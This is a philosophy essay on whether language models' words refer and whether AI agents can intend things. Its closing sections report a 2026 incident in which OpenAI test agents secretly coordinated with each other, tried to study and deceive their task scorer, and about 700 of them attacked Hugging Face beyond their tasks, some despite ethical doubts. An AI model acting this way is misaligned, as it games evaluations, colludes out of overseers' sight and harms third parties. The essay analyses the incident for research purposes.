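In the same chapter, Putnam imagines an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, so it hasn't drawn him. Putnam thought the same is true of mental images. Suppose people on a planet without trees find a splash of spilled paint that looks exactly like a tree. They may have the same mental image as someone remembering a tree, but theirs isn't an image *of* a tree.

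He then supposes that all conscious creatures have always been brains in a vat, wired to a computer that gives them normal experiences. The machinery came about by chance, so nobody who had seen a tree designed it. When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree in front of me", it isn't thinking about real trees. At most, it is thinking about trees in the computer's simulation or about the electrical signals behind them. The same applies to the word "vat", which leads Putnam to a surprising argument:

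1. If we are brains in a vat, our word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats.
2. In that case, "we are brains in a vat" means, if anything, that we are brains in a *simulated* vat.
3. That is false, because in the simulation we have ordinary bodies.
4. So if we are brains in a vat, the sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false.

Putnam then asked whether Turing's test of typed conversation could also show that a machine's words refer to the same things as ours. He called this the "Turing Test for Reference". He imagined a machine that passes the test but has no senses and no body apart from its link to a typewriter. It talks beautifully about the scenery of New England but couldn't recognise an apple if one were in front of it.

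Putnam denied that this machine refers to apples. We have "language entry rules", which take us from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and "language exit rules", which take us from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to buying them. The machine has neither. If we connected two such machines, they could keep exchanging sentences even if the rest of the world disappeared.

The machine's programmers had seen apples, so it has some causal link to them. Putnam thought this link was too weak for the machine's words to be about apples. The same machine could have existed, by a fantastic coincidence, in a world without apples. And if all the apples vanished tomorrow, it would go on using the word "apple" as before.

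### Can a model inherit reference?

Other externalists have since drawn the opposite conclusion about language models. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2024), Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, a student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. The word refers to Peano because Luke got it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

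A model's training text has the same kind of history. So if the model writes "Peano", the word may refer to Peano even though the model has had no other contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community. They count its fairly normal use of language as some evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have proved that the word refers to him.

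They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would probably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. But we may accept this so readily because Izzy is a human who wants to get out, which makes the example a less convincing guide to language models.

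Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, a reply in the same journal, objects that a word's history isn't enough for it to refer. The philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed the idea that names pass from speaker to speaker, held that each new speaker must *intend* to use the name as the previous one did. If you hear about Napoleon and give his name to your pet aardvark, you lack that intention, and your aardvark's name doesn't refer to Napoleon. It is an open question whether a language model can have such an intention.

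Ostertag adds that a word's history doesn't explain why it refers to one thing and not another. Our use of "water" goes back to H₂O, but wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, and "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Chemists' use of the word doesn't settle what it refers to either, because they apply it to different things in different experiments.

This is a good objection to the claim that history alone gives a word its reference, but a weaker one to the claim that a model can inherit reference. Something must have made "water" refer to water and not oxygen when people say it, and a model could inherit that reference, just as Luke inherited "Peano" without knowing how it came to be Peano's name.

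Koch tries to do without the intention in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. He argues that Kripke required it only to ensure that new speakers use a name as earlier ones did. Training does this for a language model by making it use words as they occur in its training text. Koch extends the argument from names to terms for kinds of thing, such as "gold" and "tiger". It doesn't cover names that a model makes up, such as one for the author of a book that doesn't exist.

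In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy reject the whole approach. They hold that people, not words, refer to things, so a model's words can't inherit reference from anyone. They also point out that names and kind terms are a small part of language. It is unclear what object the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or which place a chatbot means by "here".

They ask what we would say about a model trained on ant tracks that happened to spell out English sentences, and think we could obviously learn nothing about reference from it. An externalist can agree. Even if a model trained on Wikipedia had exactly the same weights, its words could refer to Peano while the ant-track model's words referred to nobody, because only the Wikipedia model got its words from people who were talking about him.

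### Which side do Putnam's premises favour?

The elm example supports inherited reference. If Putnam can refer to elms without being able to recognise one, then a model's inability to recognise an apple doesn't show that its word "apple" refers to nothing. The brain-in-a-vat example is only weak evidence that a model's words don't refer. Putnam removed every causal link between the brains and real trees, whereas people wrote a model's training text partly because there are trees.

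Putnam's reasons for calling the machine's link to apples too weak would also apply to people who do refer to apples. An exact copy of you could exist, by a fantastic coincidence, in a world without apples, but your own word "apple" still refers to them. An astronaut who never heard that apples had died out would go on talking about them as before, and would still mean apples.

Putnam has a better reply. Someone who confuses elms with beeches can still point to a tree and ask a botanist which kind it is. Her ignorance is limited to a few words, while the machine deals only with text. But Putnam also wrote that the determination of reference is "social and not individual". If so, it may be enough that *some* members of a community deal with apples. As Mandelkern and Linzen say, his premises therefore don't settle whether a language model's words refer to anything until we know whether the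 model is a member of the community. Training makes a model's use of "apple" depend on how millions of apple-eaters use the word, which is a closer link than the one Putnam considered.

### Words on a screen and states inside

Even if a model's words refer, it may have no beliefs. The words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things, but the book has no beliefs. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and argues that their words refer anyway. If he is right, a model's sentence about Peano can be false, but that doesn't show that the model has a false belief. Baggio and Murphy similarly accept that a model's summary of physics articles is *about* electrons, so we can check whether it is true, but they deny that the model itself refers to electrons.

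Belief requires inner states that are about something, so Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether a model's activations, rather than its output, are about anything. They argue that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this text in turn causes the activations. They add that one thing can represent another without being its direct effect. A falling barometer, for example, represents a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a drop in air pressure causes both.

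### The Chinese room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), Searle used a thought experiment to argue that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English that tells him which Chinese characters to send out when others come in. The rules are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. But Searle doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either.

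Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and moving limbs. Searle imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese.

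In a commentary published with Searle's article, Fodor agreed that following a program isn't enough for understanding, since the rules depend only on the form of the symbols. But he thought symbols could get their meaning from the right causal links to the world. In his view, the robot example shows only that a link running through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

Searle's story is also weak evidence about neural networks, because it is about what *he* would understand. The person who does the calculations for a network doesn't have to understand its output, any more than a neuron has to understand English. But Fodor still had to explain which causal links are the right ones.

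### Zebras and painted mules

A theory of belief has to allow for mistakes, so a thought can't refer to whatever causes it. Zebras cause you to think "zebra", but so does a mule painted with stripes. If the thought referred to both causes, it would mean "zebra or painted mule", and you would be right when you looked at the mule and thought "zebra".

Fodor's solution, which philosophers call asymmetric dependence, is that one causal link depends on the other. Painted mules make you think "zebra" only because zebras do. If zebras no longer had this effect on you, painted mules wouldn't either. But if you learned to spot the paint, zebras would still make you think "zebra". The thought therefore refers to zebras, and applying it to a painted mule is a mistake.

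Suppose a model's only contact with zebras is through text, and it has a state that occurs when it reads about them. Zebras can affect this state only through words. If people began to use "zebra" for mules, the trained model would still enter the state when it read the word. But if the word stopped producing the state, zebras would lose their main route to it. The link from zebras to the state therefore depends on the link from the word, and not the other way round. By Fodor's test, the state seems to be about the word "zebra" and not the animal.

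This conclusion is premature if the state has other causes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe 2025 research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. If our model's state responds to "zebra", to the French "zèbre" and to "a striped African relative of the horse", it doesn't depend on any one word. These expressions are alike in that people use them for zebras. A sceptic could still say that the state represents a long list of expressions.

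The argument raises the same problem for people who have only read about zebras. Fodor later suggested that when we rely on experts, we use them as instruments for finding out about things. A reader can use books in this way, and will change her mind if she learns that an author was describing a painted mule. A model can likewise correct its answer within a conversation if someone tells it about the paint. Whether this is enough for its words to refer to zebras depends on how much of a reader's interest in the animals themselves we think reference requires, which Fodor's theory doesn't specify.

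### The octopus

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the best-known argument that a model trained only on text can't learn what words mean. They imagine two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes the place of one of the people. It can manage small talk, but it can't help if the other person asks for advice about a coconut catapult they have invented, or about fighting off a bear with some sticks, because it has never connected any of the words to things.

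A current chatbot will readily suggest what to do with the sticks. This weakens the prediction that such a system would reveal that it doesn't understand, though the chatbot has read far more about bears than the octopus could have learned from two people's messages. Koch objects that the test is wrong in any case, because it requires a speaker to be able to pick out what her words refer to, and Luke refers to Peano without being able to pick him out.

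Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about whether the octopus represents the catapult. They mainly answer that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about particles they can't see. They cite a 2024 study by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to represent how probable each hidden state was, although the training data never showed those states directly.

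The experiment shows that a network can learn the structure of something hidden. But different things can have the same structure, as H₂O and XYZ do for everyone in 1750. To be about one of them in particular, the hypothesis has to include something like "whatever is causing *these* messages". Putnam's premises leave room for this, because he allowed that we can refer to things we have never encountered if we can describe them in terms of things we have. The octopus has encountered the messages, so it could describe their cause in terms of them. Nobody has shown that a language model's states include a hypothesis of this form.

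### Pictures and tools

Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the argument applies only to systems that take in only text. Many models now process images too, and represent a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same internal space. These models have something like one of Putnam's language entry rules, since a photograph of an apple can lead them to write "apple". Fodor's example also applies more directly to them. If a photograph of a painted mule produces a model's zebra state only because photographs of zebras do, the model has mistaken a mule for a zebra.

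Tools give a language model language exit rules. When the coding agent decides to write parse_date, its command changes the programmer's files. The agent also has a language entry rule, because running the test produces an error message if the function is missing and a different result once the function is there. Putnam's machine would have talked about apples in the same way whether or not there were any, but the agent's reports about parse_date change when the function does, provided that the agent runs the test again. So Putnam's reasons for denying that his machine refers to apples don't apply to what the agent says about parse_date, even if they apply to what it says about apples.

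The agent can also make a mistake like the one about the mule. Suppose parse_date exists, but in a file that the test doesn't load. The error message is the same as it would be if the function were missing, so the agent concludes that it is missing. If misleading messages lead the agent to this conclusion only because accurate ones do, then by Fodor's test its state means that the function is missing, and the state is false.

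## Can an AI system intend to do something?

If the coding agent wrongly concludes that parse_date is missing, it will probably write a second copy. Most programmers would say that it intends to. That description attributes more to the agent than a belief and a desire, because someone can believe that a function is missing and want working code without having decided what to do.

### Settling what to do

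Some philosophers have tried to explain intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that they are a separate kind of mental state, because people make plans. We often decide in advance what we will do. Suppose two trains would suit you equally well and you decide on the 9:15. You may still like the other train just as much, but you stop comparing them and stick to your choice unless something changes. You also now have to plan how to reach the station in time. Bratman (1987) therefore treats intentions as elements of partial plans, whose details we can fill in later.

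Bratman held that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, because plans have to fit together. He can therefore explain why Mary could want both to fetch the juice and to stay on the sofa, but couldn't sensibly intend both.

Bratman also separated intending from trying. He imagined playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each has a target that is hard to hit, and he knows that the machines will shut down if he is about to hit both. Aiming at both is still reasonable, because it improves his chance of hitting one. But intending to hit each target would be unreasonable, because those intentions would conflict with what he knows. So he is trying to hit each target without intending to hit either one in particular. Similarly, an agent that starts two incompatible repairs to see which one works has a goal, but it may not yet intend to finish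 either repair.

Having a function requires much less than having an intention. A smoke alarm's function is to warn people about fires, but if its siren breaks, it doesn't look for another way to warn them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action distinguishes purposeful activity from involuntary behaviour, and a spider that walks round a stone may be acting purposefully even if it didn't plan its route.

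Suppose the coding agent could either write parse_date or install a library that contains it. If it intends to write the function, it should stop comparing the two options and work out where the new code should go. It should avoid changes that would get in the way, and try again if its first version fails. It should also drop the plan if it finds the function in another file.

### Ryle on acts of will and motives

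Ryle thought that philosophers had invented a special mental act, the volition or act of will, to explain how a mind gets a body to move. He pointed out in *The Concept of Mind* that nobody ever reports having performed two difficult volitions before lunch. His main argument was another regress, like the one about rules:

1. Suppose that pulling a trigger is voluntary only if an act of will causes it.
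2. We can then ask whether the act of will is voluntary.
3. If it is, an earlier act of will must have caused it, and so on without end.
4. If it isn't, the person couldn't help willing to pull the trigger, and it would be absurd to call the pulling voluntary.

The regress is a good argument against explaining all voluntary action by inner acts. It doesn't apply to Bratman's account, because he took an intention to be a state, like a belief, and refused to reduce intentions to volitions. We don't perform states, so the question of whether we performed them voluntarily doesn't arise. But the regress is a reason not to expect a special event in a network's activations that makes everything after it intentional.

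Ryle also noticed that a person can do something voluntarily without wanting to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him gives his example of a weary sailor in a storm, who works voluntarily but reluctantly.

Ryle treated motives as dispositions. When we say that a man boasted out of vanity, we mean that he tends to do whatever he thinks will win admiration and that the boast fits this pattern, not that he felt a pang of vanity just before it. The pattern doesn't explain why he boasted at that moment, so we also have to mention the occasion. In another of his examples, a man passes the salt out of politeness, but he passes it at that moment because he heard his neighbour ask for it.

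Donald Davidson at first held a similar view of intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he argued in 1963 that when we give the intention with which someone acts, we redescribe the action in terms of her reasons and don't refer to a further state. He later changed his mind because people can intend to do something before they have taken any step towards doing it. Someone may intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there is no action to redescribe.

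Michael Thompson, inspired by Elizabeth Anscombe, replies that intending is a way of already being under way, even if one has barely begun, and not a mental state. On this view, an agent whose list of steps ends with "update the documentation" might already be on its way to updating it. Mistakes are a problem for the view. If a woman intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turn, it is odd to say she is on her way to doing something she can no longer do.

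### Intentions as causes

Fodor wanted to know what produces an action. He treated deciding as a computation over representations of possible actions, so we can think of an intention as the representation that the computation selects, which then causes the person to act.

But an intention can cause an action without the action being intentional. The encyclopedia's entry on intention describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him so nervous that he shakes, but he doesn't shake intentionally. Similarly, an AI agent could intend to stop a server and write such a long plan that the server runs out of memory and stops. Fodor therefore needs the representation to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can say what that way is.

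A functionalist can take Bratman's description as the role that defines intention. On this view, a system intends to write a function if it has a state that settles whether to do so, persists, and guides its later planning and action. The state could be a pattern of activations, or a line in a file together with whatever makes the system follow it. Fodor would also require the state to be a representation with reusable parts. Ryle would be satisfied if the system reliably acted as the plan requires and would also have done so in other circumstances.

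### Choosing a rhyme in advance

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that produces one token at a time, can plan. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it to complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model started looking for a rhyme before it wrote the second line. The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" in its activations at the end of the first line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, so the feature had affected how the model built the line. The researchers also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed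 some or because the model doesn't always plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few examples from one model, whose weights are not public, so others can't reproduce it. They distinguish forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested for both in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights.

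They used a simpler intervention. To move a model from rhymes with "sing" to rhymes with "light", they calculated

s = 1.5 × (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ is the model's average activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "sing", and a₂ is the same for "light". They added s to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With s added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". For most models, adding s produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

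To test for backward planning, the researchers took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word and hid the first line. They then gave each model fragments like "And stood for years, enduring every", with no sign that they came from a poem. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading up to that rhyme. The researchers call such planning universal, though they tested models from only four families.

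In these experiments, a state that occurs early plays part of an intention's role, because it affects which word the model ends the line with and how it leads up to that word. But both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the carrot line, so the model may have been closer to having two options than to having settled on one. The plan also lasts for only a line, and nobody has shown that the model would give it up for a good reason, such as learning that the poem was for someone who hates rabbits.

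The state could also be a prediction. A transformer's activations at the end of the first line depend only on the text so far. If nothing in that text indicates who will write the next line, the activations are the same whether the model will write that line or read someone else's. A person who guesses how a friend's couplet will end doesn't intend it to end that way. When the model writes the line, its prediction helps cause the ending it predicts, as an intention would, but that alone doesn't make it an intention.

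### Agents that work for days

Goldstein and Levinstein think it is natural to describe coding agents as having intentions. These agents break a large objective into smaller ones, edit many files, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails. They often write a list of steps and follow it. But Goldstein and Levinstein see three obstacles to this view: users set the agents' goals, the agents keep no memory between sessions, and training gives them shallow tendencies that may conflict.

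An incident in July 2026 provides evidence about all of these. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. It intended them to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

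The weakest obstacle is that users set an agent's goals. A plumber intends to mend a tap even if he is doing it because a customer asked. OpenAI gave its agents tasks and told them how to complete them, yet the agents spent days on projects that nobody at the company had asked for. They were still pursuing a passing score, so the incident doesn't show that they chose their ultimate goals, but Bratman's account doesn't require them to.

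The lack of lasting memory matters only if an intention has to outlive the session. Someone with severe amnesia can intend to finish her tea. Many of OpenAI's agents ran for several days, and their transcripts often contained many millions of tokens, so a plan could persist for a long time. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger remaining budget. The second agent continued the work and organised hundreds of others. Whether we say that the intention survived the handover or that the second agent formed its own after reading the notes depends on what we count as one agent. When a night nurse follows the day nurse's instructions, we would probably say that she has formed her own intention.

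The evidence about shallow tendencies is more troubling. As the attack gathered pace, over 90% of the agents active on the message board quickly joined it, some with little deliberation. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. They may have been following whatever the latest messages suggested, which would fit Goldstein and Levinstein's worry. But many people also join a crowd against their better judgement, and we don't usually conclude that they have no intentions.

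One agent's behaviour looks more like commitment. It promised to run an experiment that would help the others but probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, and it apparently did, while writing that its "gut" was against doing so. It acted reluctantly, like Ryle's sailor. Intentions are supposed to hold steady when inclinations change, so this is some evidence that the agent had an intention. But it might have backed out if nobody had pressed it, in which case much of what kept it to its promise was the other agent's message rather than an intention of its own.

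### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by understanding the scorer, the program that graded the tasks, and less by stealing answers.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and more than 60,000 of the messages they had sent one another. They used AI systems to analyse most of this material. For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, these systems listed every reason for joining that they could detect. The reasons included:

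| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis systems attributed to about 60 agents the main motive of understanding or getting access to the scorer, and to about 30 the main motive of finding solutions or records. The investigators had no time to check these judgements in detail, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the analysis, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The figures are therefore better evidence of what motivated most of the agents than of what motivated any one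 of them.

Ryle would accept the motive if the attack fitted a wider pattern of doing whatever seemed likely to reveal how the scorer worked, and there is good evidence of such a pattern. Before the attack, the agents had spent days on other projects to study or deceive the scorer. They had also worked out what answers to submit, so they had little reason to break in just to steal them. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when they found nothing useful about the scorer, though this is weak evidence because many agents stopped running at about the same time. Ryle would add that they joined when they did because a message announced that an attack was possible. He would treat what the agents wrote about their reasons as one part of the pattern, with no more authority than the rest.

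On Putnam's account, the claim is true of an agent if it had a state that played the role of wanting to understand the scorer. Such a state should have produced different behaviour when combined with different beliefs. The agents believed that the scorer would check *how* they had reached their answers, which explains why they didn't just submit them. According to the investigators, this belief was false, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. An agent that learned this should have lost interest in the scorer and submitted its answer. If it kept attacking Hugging Face instead, it probably had some other motive. Putnam might also have objected to ascribing the motive to the whole group, just as he refused to count a swarm of bees as one creature in pain.

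Fodor would require more than the right pattern. Each agent would need a representation that meant something like "find out how the scorer works", and that representation would have to help cause the agent to join, through reasoning that made sense given its meaning. The agents' written reasoning contains many sentences with this meaning. But written reasoning can leave out what really moved an agent, and Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and just hoped to find something interesting. An agent might also have written about the scorer because every message it had just read mentioned it, and joined because the others were joining. The sentence would then fit the pattern that interested Ryle but lack the causal role that Fodor required.

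Researchers could test this by giving new agents the same messages without the references to the scorer, or by changing the activations that represent the scorer, and seeing whether the agents still joined. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't do these tests on it. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't run it either.
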